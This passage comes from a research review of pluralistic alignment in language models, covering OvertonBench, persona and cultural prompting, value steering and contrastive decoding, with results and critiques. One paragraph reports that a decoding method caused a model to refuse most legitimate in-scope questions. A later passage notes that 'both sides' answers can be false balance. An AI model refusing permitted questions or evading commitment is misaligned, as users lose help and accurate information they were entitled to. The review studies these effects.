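- Yes, because the foods may make people ill.
- Yes, because people have a right to know how their food was produced.
- No, because a label would suggest a danger that does not exist.
- No, because everyone would pay for a label that few people want.

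The person who fears illness and the person who wants to know how food is produced both want labels, but the scientific reviews do not support the first person's premise. If the window is a set of conclusions, it includes "yes", and one argument for labels is enough. If it also includes people's reasons, the health argument should stay out. A good answer would argue for labels from the right to know, then mention that many people want them for fear of illness and say what the evidence shows. Because the answer is accurate about that evidence, the person with that fear might well feel poorly represented, and a score that relied on their rating would fall.

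Someone still has to rule out the health argument, because a survey of the public would keep it in. A panel of toxicologists could do this, but would have no special standing to rule out the right-to-know argument. It seems sensible to let evidence settle the factual premises and let people's opinions decide which values the answer includes. Some claims depend on both, however. Whether existing studies are enough to rule out harm over several decades depends partly on the evidence and partly on how much certainty a person wants before eating something.

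### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 people in the United States for their benchmark, OvertonBench, and matched them to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. They used 60 questions. Fifteen were on political subjects such as gun control and tariffs, and 45 were on everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each participant took three questions and did the following for each:

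1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They read answers from eight models and rated from 1 to 5 how far each answer represented their perspective.
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

A clustering program then grouped people who had voted alike, with the number of groups set separately for each question, and the researchers treated each group as one viewpoint. People approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so the groups' views clearly differed but overlapped. A model's answer counted as covering a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4, which meant "mostly represented".

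Suppose five groups give an answer average ratings of 4.4, 4.1, 3.6, 2.9 and 2.2. Two of the five reach the threshold, so coverage is 0.4. If the group at 3.6 contains half of all participants and the two above it contain 25% between them, the weighted coverage is 0.25. Lowering the threshold to 3.6 would raise coverage to 0.6 and weighted coverage to 0.75. The researchers tried thresholds from 3.6 to 4 and found that the three best models stayed the same, although some lower-ranked models changed places.

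Poole-Dayan and colleagues report OvertonScores of 0.35–0.41 for the eight models, adjusted for question difficulty. The table compares these with the scores for an answer that covers just one viewpoint and for all eight models' answers pooled, where a viewpoint counts as covered if any model covers it.

| | Viewpoints count equally | Weighted by number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest model (Gemma 3-27B) | 0.350 | 0.429 |
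| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Highest model (DeepSeek V3) | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| One viewpoint per question | 0.169 | 0.524 (the largest) |
| All eight models pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |

The unweighted scores look worse than they should because some of the viewpoints belonged to a single person. Each question had about 60 participants. On the question about gay conversion, the program found 13 groups, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer covered two of them, for a score of 0.154. Those two groups contained 82% of the participants, so the other 11 had about one person each. A score that counts each of these small groups as much as the majority measures how well a model caters to unusual opinions, and nobody should expect one answer to reach 1.

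The weighted scores do not have this problem, and they are still low. Seven of the eight models scored below 0.524, the score a model would get by satisfying only the largest group on every question. On gun control, seven models covered none of the six viewpoints, not even the one held by about 61% of participants. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more in large groups, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. Their formal definition depends on whether most holders of a view feel represented, and the average can give a different result. Ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 average 3.4, even though three of the five people felt fully represented.

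The rating question may also be part of the problem. Someone who wants stricter gun laws and reads a careful survey of the debate will find their view in one paragraph and views they reject in the rest, so they could reasonably say that the answer represents them only in part. If each of the five groups in the worked example gave such a survey an average rating of 3.9, its coverage would be zero. A one-sided answer that one group rated 4.5 and everyone else rated 1 would score higher, at 0.2, even though the benchmark is supposed to reward answers like the survey.

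### Coverage and neutrality

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores on the 15 political questions with an earlier study of political slant, in which people compared pairs of answers and judged which side each one favoured. Surprisingly, among the seven models in both studies, those that people judged more neutral tended to have lower coverage (a correlation of −0.41). The researchers conclude that neutrality and pluralism are different. A model can seem neutral by giving a bland centrist answer that leaves out other views, while one that states several views clearly may seem biased.

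The distinction is sound, but the evidence for a trade-off is weak. With seven models, a correlation of that size would occur by chance about a third of the time. The finding also depends heavily on OpenAI's o4-mini, which people had judged the second most slanted model but which had the highest coverage on the political questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrate their method with a question on carbon emissions, where o4-mini's answer covered only one of four viewpoints, the support for regulation shared by 80% of participants. On at least some questions, o4-mini seems to have scored well by taking the popular side, which would also explain why people found it slanted.

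No model did best on every type of question. DeepSeek V3 had the highest score on questions about everyday values (0.492) and the lowest on the political ones (0.219). Meta has said it wanted Llama 4 to articulate both sides of contentious issues, but Llama 4 Maverick scored no better than the older Llama 3.3 (0.384 against 0.397). Companies' own tests of even-handedness may therefore be a poor guide to how well their models cover the range of reasonable views.

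### Letting a model do the rating

Collecting human ratings for every new model is slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried to predict them. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written opinion and the same person's ratings of other models' answers, and asked it to predict the next rating. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than averaging the person's other ratings, which was off by 0.70.

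The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the automated and the human scores, but this overstates the judge's accuracy. In each test they replaced the human ratings of one model with predictions and kept the human ratings of the other seven, so most of the ranking could hardly change. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. This is mostly because of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked second from last on these questions and the judge ranked first. Without Claude, the correlation is about 0.68. The researchers recommend the judge only for narrowing a long list of candidates before people rate the finalists, but even then it could discard a good model.

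They also used the judge to score three models from the second half of 2025 on the political questions. Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.348 and 0.327, close to o4-mini, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, below all the others. The judge's score for Claude was off by 0.10, so gaps of this size may be due to errors in its scoring. No comparable human ratings exist for these models or their successors.

An automated judge also has to recognise viewpoints in a text, and models have trouble with that. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 762 opinions on 100 controversial topics, taken from the debate website Kialo. GPT-4o rewrote each opinion as five Reddit-style forum posts. Models then had to count the distinct opinions in a passage, match arguments to the opinions they expressed, and identify which side a mixed passage favoured. The models tended to count too many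 opinions, and they misread passages in which the writer concedes a point before rejecting it. A judge with the same weakness might mistake a conceded point for a represented view and give a one-sided answer credit for balance.

### What a prompt adds

Poole-Dayan and colleagues left how to elicit more pluralistic answers to later work, so OvertonBench does not show whether asking for several views helps. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) addressed that question in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* by comparing two prompts with two more elaborate methods. With the plain prompt, they asked for a one-paragraph analysis of a topic. With the pluralism prompt, they asked for a balanced discussion from perspectives "such as historical, technical, ethical, social, economic, and future-oriented viewpoints".

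One of the elaborate methods was Modular Pluralism, a system that Feng and colleagues published in 2024. In the version that Fu and colleagues tested, six small models comment on the question, and a larger model combines their comments into one answer. Each small model is trained on a different collection of opinionated text. The small models supply the views, so the larger one does not have to generate them, but every answer requires running seven models.

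Fu and colleagues' own method trains one model to write a list of perspectives followed by a summary in ordinary prose. The model learns first from 16,000 examples and then through reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. An answer can earn up to 1.5 points for covering a set of reference perspectives, 0.3 for not repeating itself and 0.2 for keeping to the format.

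To measure coverage, the program compares the meaning of each perspective in the answer with that of each reference. It accepts a pair only if each is the other's closest match and the two are similar enough, and then removes both, so one vague sentence cannot earn credit for several references. Training without this rule lowered one small model's score on questions with five references from 54.6 to 39.4. Without the points for not repeating, answers kept growing longer during training because the model could gain coverage by padding.

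The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and two larger systems. The value test column gives a separate program's estimate of the average probability, in percent, that an answer implies a reference perspective. The other column gives results on an adjusted version of OvertonBench.

| Method | Value test | Adjusted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, plain prompt | 21.0 | not reported |
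| Qwen3-8B, pluralism prompt | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for coverage | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, pluralism prompt | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The pluralism prompt raised Qwen3-8B's score on the value test by 6.3 points, and training raised it by 26.2. However, the value test favours the trained model because it uses the same dataset as the training. A language model wrote most of the dataset's reference perspectives, which people then checked. These perspectives describe values, rights and duties. The trained model had been trained on thousands of lists of them, while the other models were prompted to look for historical and technical angles. Prompting for values, rights and duties might have closed part of the gap, but Fu and colleagues did not try it.

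On OvertonBench, which neither method had trained for, GPT-5.4 with the pluralism prompt moved slightly ahead of the trained Qwen3-8B, so an instruction was enough for a strong model to match a specially trained small one. The trained model still did clearly better than the same model with the prompt. None of these figures is comparable with the 0.35–0.41 from the human study, because Fu and colleagues changed the judge's instructions. They pointed out that the original judge often favours an answer that takes one side, and told theirs to look for at least one clear perspective that matched the participant's view. This is fairer to an answer that surveys a debate, but the score no longer predicts whether people would feel represented by the answer.

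An answer can score high on the value test without setting out a disagreement. A trained model listed ten perspectives on whether to play video games at work when there is no work to do. They included happiness, productivity, the right to privacy and the duty to contribute to society. These are considerations, and one person could accept all ten. A user who wanted to know what people conclude, and why they disagree, would have to work that out from the list.

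### Personas and higher temperature

One can also ask many times under different conditions instead of requesting several views at once. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) had five models write reviews of 100 books and compared them with readers' reviews from Goodreads. In one condition, the models received a plain request at a temperature of 0.7. In another, they received the same request at 1.5, which makes the choice of words more random. In a third, each request asked the model to write as a different invented person.

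The researchers measured variety at two levels, which they call aspects and perspectives. An aspect is a group of sentences from the human reviews with similar meanings, such as complaints about a slow plot. To find the perspectives, they counted how many of each review's sentences fell into each aspect and used these counts to sort the reviews into five types. The table gives the percentage of the human aspects and perspectives that appeared at least once among a model's reviews of a book, averaged over the books.

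| Model | Aspects: plain | Aspects: high temp. | Aspects: personas | Perspectives: plain | Perspectives: high temp. | Perspectives: personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4 | 51.9 | 65.5 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 76.1 | 92.2 | 31.7 | 36.4 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8 | 76.9 | 97.9 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.7 | 83.8 | 75.6 | 43.4 | 51.6 | 39.5 |
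| OLMo 2 7B | 59.3 | 74.4 | 69.1 | 38.4 | 44.7 | 44.4 |

Personas and a high temperature both helped the models mention more aspects of a book. Personas worked better for GPT-4.1 mini, Llama and Gemini, and a high temperature worked better for the two OLMo models. With personas, Gemini mentioned nearly every aspect that human reviewers mention, but its reviews covered only about a third of the human review types. No model in any condition covered more than 51.6% of the types, while a separate set of human reviews covered 97.6%. The models could raise any given point about a book, but they combined the points in much the same way each time.

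The size of that gap depends on how the researchers described the reviews. They counted sentences, so a long review and a short one with the same balance of praise and complaint could be classed as different types. If human reviews vary more in length, some of the perspectives counted as missing may differ only in length from those that were covered. The study also counts a view as covered if it appears in any one of about a hundred reviews, which is much easier to achieve than fitting every view into one answer. A user could adapt the method by asking the model to answer as several invented people and then merge the answers, though Majer and colleagues did not test the merging.

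### Fewer different answers, or one longer answer

Researchers often criticise post-training for making a model's answers more alike, an effect known as mode collapse. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the variety survives within a single answer. After post-training, a model gives nearly the same answer each time, but that answer is longer and combines points that the base model spread over several short answers.

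Lake and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B, a base model, with its chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions. The chat version's answers were about eleven times as long, and five answers to the same question shared roughly twice as much of their vocabulary. GPT-4 classified most of the base model's answers as a plain "yes" or "no", and a much larger share of the chat version's as "both". On a smaller set of open-ended questions, they looked for information that the base model gave and the chat version left out. Most of it came from answers that GPT-4 rated as unhelpful, such as a string of computer code in reply to an ordinary question.

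This is an improvement for someone who asks once, because most people who read a single answer would miss a view that appears in only one of every five. It also fits Sorensen's suggestion that post-training can help with Overton pluralism if raters like answers that cover several sides. The models are old and small, and automated judges did most of the measuring, but chatbots still tend to answer contested questions with a survey of the arguments.

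The low scores on OvertonBench do not contradict this, because the two studies compare a model's answers with different things. Lake and colleagues used the base model's answers for comparison, and they acknowledge that they could not detect views missing from the base model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used the views of people, who formed nearly eight groups per question on average. An answer that argued "yes" and "no" well enough to satisfy one group on each side would cover two of the eight, or 0.25. A post-trained model can therefore include most of the base model's views in its answer and still omit many of the views people hold.

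The two studies disagree more directly about whether "both" is a good answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions too artificial for measuring pluralism. False balance is another problem. One question in Lake and colleagues' set is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and an answer that presents both sides counts as pluralistic in their results, just as it would for a real controversy. The shift from "yes" and "no" to "both" may therefore be partly a model learning to cover several views and partly a model learning to avoid committing itself.

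## Telling a model to answer from a given perspective or set of values

Sometimes a user wants one side of a question, argued as someone who holds that view would argue it. The instruction may name a group ("answer as a shopkeeper on one of the car-free streets") or a value ("put access for people with limited mobility first"). A model that follows such instructions faithfully has steerable pluralism. The instruction can fail by leaving the answer unchanged, by moving it away from the named perspective, or by moving it so far towards that perspective that it becomes a caricature.

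A model told to answer from a given perspective should be judged by how closely its answers match the people or values named, not by how much its answers change. Suppose a city's shopkeepers rate the expansion of car-free streets 5 out of 10 on average, while a model's ordinary answers amount to a 7. Told to answer as a shopkeeper, a faithful model moves to 5. A model that stays at 7 is wrong by 2 points, and one that moves to 8 is wrong by 3. A model that plays a furious shopkeeper and gives the plan 1 out of 10 has moved in the right direction but too far, and is wrong by 4. The user would have learned more about shopkeepers from the model that ignored the instruction and stayed at 7.

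### Movement and fidelity

Some tests measure how far a prompt shifts a model's responses, but not whether they become more like those of the people described. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling et al., 2024) defines steerability as how far prompting can shift a model's behaviour from its baseline. Its benchmark adds statements about a persona to the system prompt, then asks questions on 32 dimensions of personality, politics, ethics and attitude to risk. Many models of the time had limited steerability, because their baselines already leaned one way and they often moved more easily in one direction than the other. *Benchmarking Pluralistic Alignment Through Persona-Conditioned Behavioral Evaluation* similarly reports that some models' responses drifted by almost 12% from the baseline when given personas of different backgrounds.

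A test of fidelity needs a target. For groups, it usually comes from a survey. For values, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *ValueFlow*, set one by stating how strongly the answer should express each value. If a prompt x names values a₁, a₂ and so on, with target strengths λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the answer y succeeds if

I(y | x, aᵢ) ≈ λᵢ for every i

where I is the strength with which the answer expresses the value. Measuring I is difficult. When several models rated the same texts from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to 10 (strongly supports it), they disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value in 48% of cases. Kim and colleagues therefore had a judge model rank each answer among five reference texts with known scores, and calculated a score from its position. Ranking reduced the disagreement to 29%, which is still a lot.

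### One value at a time

The clearest case of prompts pushing a model the wrong way comes from *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024), which used GPT-4 to write 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and the values behind them. In one, a friend has cooked you a dish you dislike. Eating it acknowledges the friend's care, while leaving it is honest about your feelings. A model's choices across many dilemmas indicate which values it puts first.

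To test steering, Chiu and colleagues took principles from OpenAI's Model Spec and had GPT-4-turbo sort the values for and against each one. For "Protect people's privacy", privacy and confidentiality were on one side, and transparency, curiosity and freedom of expression on the other. They repeated the sorting ten times and gave each value a weight p, according to how often it appeared. If the model's choices favoured a value n times, that value contributed n × p, and the score for the principle was

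score = total for the supporting values − total for the opposing values

GPT-4-turbo scored 6.0 − 7.5 = −1.5 on privacy, so it leaned towards disclosure. Chiu and colleagues then wrote one system prompt in favour of privacy and another in favour of disclosure. Both made the model favour privacy more, so the disclosure prompt had the opposite of its intended effect. On the principle "Don't try to change anyone's mind", both prompts strengthened the model's preference for openness and respect. Chiu and colleagues concluded that users cannot effectively steer a model's priorities with system prompts.

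The evidence is too limited to support such a broad conclusion. The privacy score is based on 14 counted values and the other on five, so a few different choices could reverse either result. GPT-4-turbo is also very outdated, and later models respond more to such prompts. Kim and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4, on 500 questions. Their prompts named one of 32 values and a level, from "strongly rejects" to "strongly values". Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two open models shifted a lot in both directions. Claude 4 Sonnet and the open model Phi-4 shifted little, especially when told to reject benevolence or concern for everyone's welfare.

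The effect of prompting also depended on the value. Conformity scores hardly moved in either direction. Prompts raised hedonism scores but did little to lower them. Security scores were already high, so prompts could mostly only lower them. A model that keeps expressing benevolence when told to reject it fails by Kim and colleagues' definition, though its developer may regard that as a success. Their main results also report how far each score moved rather than how close it came to the target, so "strongly steerable" still mainly means that a model's scores move a lot.

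### Several values at once

Most real perspectives combine several values, and prompts seem to work less well as the number grows. In *Generative value conflicts reveal LLM priorities* (2025), Liu and colleagues studied situations in which values conflict, such as honesty and helpfulness. According to *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), they found that a system prompt improved alignment by about 23% for three values (helpful, honest and harmless), but by only about 4% for six values based on the Model Spec. The number of values may not be the only reason. Developers also most often train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, so a prompt about those values may ask for something the model already does well.

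Mahajan and colleagues went up to 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity. Their test worked as follows:

1. They asked a model which of two values mattered more, for many pairs, and let it answer "equal preference" or "depends". The clear answers gave its stated ranking.
2. They gave it 3,000 dilemmas and made it choose one of two actions in each. The values that won most often gave its revealed ranking.
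3. They put the stated ranking in the system prompt and ran the dilemmas again.

They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a value's positions in the two rankings, and n is the number of values, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n(n² − 1))

ρ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If each of the 16 values is four places out, ρ is 0.62. Adding the ranking to the prompt lowered ρ for many models, including all the Claude models tested, when it should have raised it. A few small models improved modestly. The prompt listed the priorities the models had stated themselves, so it did not ask them to adopt someone else's.

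A ranking of 16 values implies 120 separate priorities, one for each pair, compared with 15 for six values and 3 for three. A ranking such as "truthfulness above kindness" also doesn't specify whether to avoid a trivial inaccuracy when the truth would cause great distress. Someone who sincerely held that ranking might still choose kindness in that case, and the test would count that choice as inconsistent. When models were allowed to answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time. The rankings from forced choices may therefore be partly an artefact of the test, and the fall in ρ is weaker evidence of disobedience than it looks.

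Kim and colleagues also found that opposed values interfered with each other when combined. When a prompt named two similar values, their effects roughly added up, and asking for more of one than the other shifted the answer toward it. But when told to strongly reject two opposed values, models often expressed much less of one while the other barely fell or even rose slightly. With five values at different strengths, the one with the strongest positive target dominated the answer, and instructions to reject the others mostly just weakened them. For the question about car-free streets, naming the one or two values that matter most is probably better than giving the model a complete moral outlook, though none of these studies tested this directly.

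### Speaking for a country

Researchers can compare a model's answers for a given country with those of real people there. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023, later extended to models from 2024) put ten survey questions, on matters such as respect for authority, to five OpenAI models. An established method turns the ten answers into a point on a map with two axes, one from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. National surveys gave the real positions of 107 countries and territories.

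Without further instructions, all five models' points were near those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Tao and colleagues then told each model to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country, a method they call cultural prompting. They averaged over ten wordings, except with GPT-3, and measured the straight-line distance between the model's point and the country's.

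| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The share of countries that improved is a poor summary because it counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one. GPT-3 improved for more countries than GPT-4o did, but its average distance fell by only 0.28, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4o.

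The prompt worked very well for Jordan, reducing the distance between GPT-4o's answers and the Jordanian average from 4.10 to 0.36. But it made the answers for Finland less typical of the country. GPT-4o's ordinary answers were only 0.20 from the Finnish average, and telling it to answer as a Finn increased the distance to 2.43. The results for Switzerland, Luxembourg and Andorra were similar.

Eren, Cook and colleagues (*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, 2026) repeated the test on five open models, including Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and report that naming a country still had a consistent effect. They also used software that tries different wordings and keeps those that bring the model's point closest to the country's. The resulting prompts usually did better than a fixed sentence telling the model which country it was a citizen of. This method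 needs survey data for the country. It could also select a wording that gives the right point from wrong answers, because many combinations of ten answers give the same two coordinates.

In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, a different survey with 24 questions and six dimensions. They measured a model's distance from a country by adding up the differences on all six dimensions. Five of the models were closest to the United States when the prompt named no country. Naming one of six countries brought seven of the eight models closer to the named country overall. The total distance for DeepSeek V3.1 fell by about 24%, from 1,037 to 792, while Llama 3.1 moved further from the named country in five of the six cases.

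With France, the prompt again made things worse. When told to answer as French, the models were on average about 22 points further from France than without the instruction, and all were closer to the United States than to France. GPT-5, for instance, was 159 points from France and 75 from the United States. Luther and Brown take this as evidence that American culture dominates the models' idea of the West. They studied only six countries, so they can't show whether other European countries would give the same result.

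Naming a country changes newer models' answers, usually in the right direction, but newer models don't reliably match real populations better than older ones. GPT-4, the oldest model in the study, came closest. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 varied their answers most from country to country, but neither was among the three closest models, and Luther and Brown conclude that the two models' answers shifted too far.

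### Caricature and flattening

In Luther and Brown's study, the models failed in two ways when told to answer as Japanese. The real survey gives Japan a very high score for "masculinity", its term for an emphasis on competition and achievement, but the models scored low and did not shift when given the instruction. On other questions they went too far. They were surprisingly strict about following company rules and showed little interest in free time, which pushed one dimension well below the real figure. These answers resemble a foreigner's idea of a Japanese office worker. An average over several dimensions can hide such mistakes, because a model may improve on four of them and turn the other two into a stereotype.

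Models may misportray a group partly because outsiders wrote much of the training text about it. A text about farmers may come from a farmer, a journalist or a comedian, and "answer as a farmer" doesn't specify which one to imitate. As with "tell me the truth", the phrase also steers the model toward texts that contain it, and few farmers start by saying that they are speaking as a farmer.

Flattening is a separate mistake, in which the model leaves out differences within the group. If 60% of shopkeepers oppose a closure and 40% support it, a model that answers as a shopkeeper and opposes it every time gives the most common view accurately but never expresses the minority view. Wang and Morgenstern (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that language models are likely to make both mistakes. Their evidence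 comes from studies of four models, involving 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities. They urge caution about replacing human participants with models wherever people's identities matter to the task.

The tests of cultural prompting cannot detect flattening, because they compare a model's average with a country's average. Suppose half of a country's people choose 1 on a scale from 1 to 5 and half choose 5. A model that always answers 3 matches the average but gives an answer that nobody chose. Asking a model to answer as the "average" person, as Tao and colleagues did, encourages such answers. Prompting a model with many invented personas can widen the range of points it raises, as the book-review experiment in the previous section showed, but it does not make any single persona accurate.

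### The pull of the assistant

When a persona prompt fails, either the model cannot produce the right answer or the prompt does not get it to. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two with a simple sum:

total shortfall = (best possible answer − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − what the user gets)

Vafa and colleagues call the first part the producibility gap and the second the steerability gap. Suppose the best possible answer is worth 10, the best the model can produce is worth 9, and the user gets one worth 5. The producibility gap is then 1 and the steerability gap is 4. To isolate the steerability gap, they showed people something a model had produced and asked them to get the same model to reproduce it. Their main study used image generators, and raters were dissatisfied with 60% of the attempts. A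 smaller study with language models gave similar results.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, think that post-training causes much of the steerability gap in language models. A model keeps returning to its assistant character. Told to answer as a six-year-old, it still gives the melting point of iron as 1,538°C. Their remedy, contrastive decoding, runs the model twice for each token, once with the persona in the system prompt and once with an ordinary prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". It then favours tokens that the persona makes more likely:

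new probability ∝ p(persona) × (p(persona) / p(default))^α

The sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. α sets the strength of the method, and at α = 0 the persona prompt works as usual. In an invented example, the child's answer could continue with "1,538" or "really" (as in "really hot"). The persona prompt gives these probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the default prompt gives them 95% and 5%. The probability of "1,538" falls to 22% at α = 1 and to 3% at α = 2. The method changes nothing inside the model, so any improvement comes from behaviour the model could already produce.

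The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, one of the five open models in the study. The first row gives its score on Miehling and colleagues' benchmark with a single persona statement. The next two rows give its accuracy on school mathematics problems when it was told to play a weak or a strong student. The last row gives the gap, in school grades, between the requested reading level and the level of its writing.

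| | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona steerability (0 to 1) | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy as a weak student | 91.0% | 31.5% | 11.0% |
| Accuracy as a strong student | 92.5% | 90.0% | 75.5% |
| Error in reading level | 3.36 | 2.09 | 1.78 |

Across the five models, the persona score rose by 0.07 to 0.13 at α = 2. Only the last row measures how closely a model matches a definite target, and there the error fell by nearly half. A high α could well turn a persona into a caricature, because the formula pushes away from the assistant and contains nothing to stop it at the right place. For example, a model that gets 91% right is plainly not playing a weak student, but real students who struggle with mathematics may get far more than 11% right.

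The method can also damage other behaviour. When Dong and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to answer only questions in one field, it accepted 99% of the legitimate questions at α = 0 but only 44% at α = 2. These figures contradict their description of acceptance as stable. When they contrasted the instruction with a prompt describing the specific fault, an over-helpful assistant that answers everything, acceptance stayed at 97%, but the model refused fewer of the irrelevant questions. They recommend starting with an α between 0.5 and 1. The method roughly doubles the computation and requires access to the token scores, so people using a chatbot through its website can't apply it.

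### A model's own values and prompted ones

Caricature may also come from how a prompt acts inside the model. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied ten basic human values, such as achievement, benevolence and security, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B. They collected answers to thousands of real user queries, with and without a system prompt that prioritized one value. In each condition, they took the average activations for answers that expressed the value and subtracted the average for answers that did not. This gave two steering directions for each value, one for unprompted expression and one for prompted expression.

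The two directions partly overlapped. Adding the model's own direction to its activations raised its score for the value by an average of 1.86 points on a six-point questionnaire in English, and adding the prompted direction raised it by 2.44. When Han and colleagues removed the overlap, the prompted direction still raised scores by 1.31 points, but the model's own direction raised them by only 0.23. Much of what the prompted direction added was similar for all ten values, which the researchers interpret as a general tendency to comply with the prompt, separate from the meaning of any one value.

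The prompted direction also narrowed the model's vocabulary. When steered towards achievement with this direction, the model often used the words "achievement", "growth" and "goals", whereas steering with its own direction produced "work", "project" and "high". Even without steering, answers written under a value prompt were less varied than ordinary answers of similar length. This could explain why a model told to value achievement keeps talking about achievement, unlike an ambitious person, who mostly talks about their work.

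Steering with the model's own direction is therefore a possible remedy. Its effect is slightly smaller, but the wording is more natural. However, it requires access to the model's activations, and a rise in a questionnaire score is another measure of how much the answers changed. Kim and colleagues found that methods of this kind gave only limited control in their tests.

### Describing people by their values

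A prompt can also replace the name of a group with a description of what its members value. Kim and colleagues built such profiles for 22 groups from 5% of the data in OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions. They tested how well models predicted each group's most common answer. Using the profile instead of the group's name raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3 32B, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4, and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4.

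Phi-4's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 57.4% for religious groups but fell by about 3 points for groups defined by region or income. Part of the overall gain may come from the survey data that the profiles drew on, which the prompts with only a group's name lacked. The approach still makes sense for a user who knows the people concerned. A model has less to fill in with a stereotype when it is given "a shopkeeper who depends on deliveries, likes the quieter street and worries about older customers" than when it is given only "a shopkeeper".

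### Training a model to take perspectives

Developers can also train a model to answer from a given perspective or set of values. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that has worked well for mathematics and programming. The model writes out its reasoning and then answers, and a program gives it one point if the answer is right and none otherwise.

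An answer from a given perspective counts as "right" if it matches the label in the dataset. In Value Kaleidoscope, the model is given a situation, such as stealing food to feed orphans, and a value, such as the right to life. It must classify whether the value supports the action, opposes it or does neither. In OpinionQA, it must give a group's most common answer to a survey question. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

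| Model and method | Value Kaleidoscope | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompt only | 76.5 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompt only | 62.4 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the answers | 77.1 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompt only | 65.5 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on the answers | 78.8 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reinforcement learning | 81.3 | 70.2 |

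Reinforcement learning raised Llama's accuracy by nearly 19 points on both tests and put it ahead of the much larger GPT-4.1. Ordinary training on the labelled answers, with no written reasoning, added more than 14 points, so most of the gain did not depend on the reasoning. Reinforcement learning contributed the remaining 4 or 5 points and needed fewer examples to match the other methods.

The training also changed how Llama reasoned. Zhang and colleagues showed its written reasoning to another model, without saying which perspective it was meant to represent, and asked that model to infer Llama's answer. On OpinionQA, it inferred correctly 70% of the time, compared with 79% before training. On Value Kaleidoscope, where the figure hardly changed, they read 20 of the cases where the inferred answer was wrong and found that Llama had considered more than one view in all of them. Reasoning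 of this kind makes Llama's decision harder to follow, but a model that weighs objections before answering is perhaps less likely to caricature the perspective it is given.

The gains apply to questions like those in the training data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs labelled examples from the same domain, and nobody has thousands of labelled opinions from a group as small as the shopkeepers on two streets. The reward for group perspectives also favours the majority's answer. If 55% of a group choose one answer and 45% another, the model gets its point only for the first, so it learns to answer for the whole group as the 55% would.

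## Matching how often each opinion is held

A model can represent the minority in a divided group as well as the majority if it gives each answer about as often as the group does, which is distributional pluralism. In the notation of Wu and Bodhwani, the condition is

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y is an answer and g is the population. P_M is the model's probability of giving the answer, and P_H is the share of people who give it.

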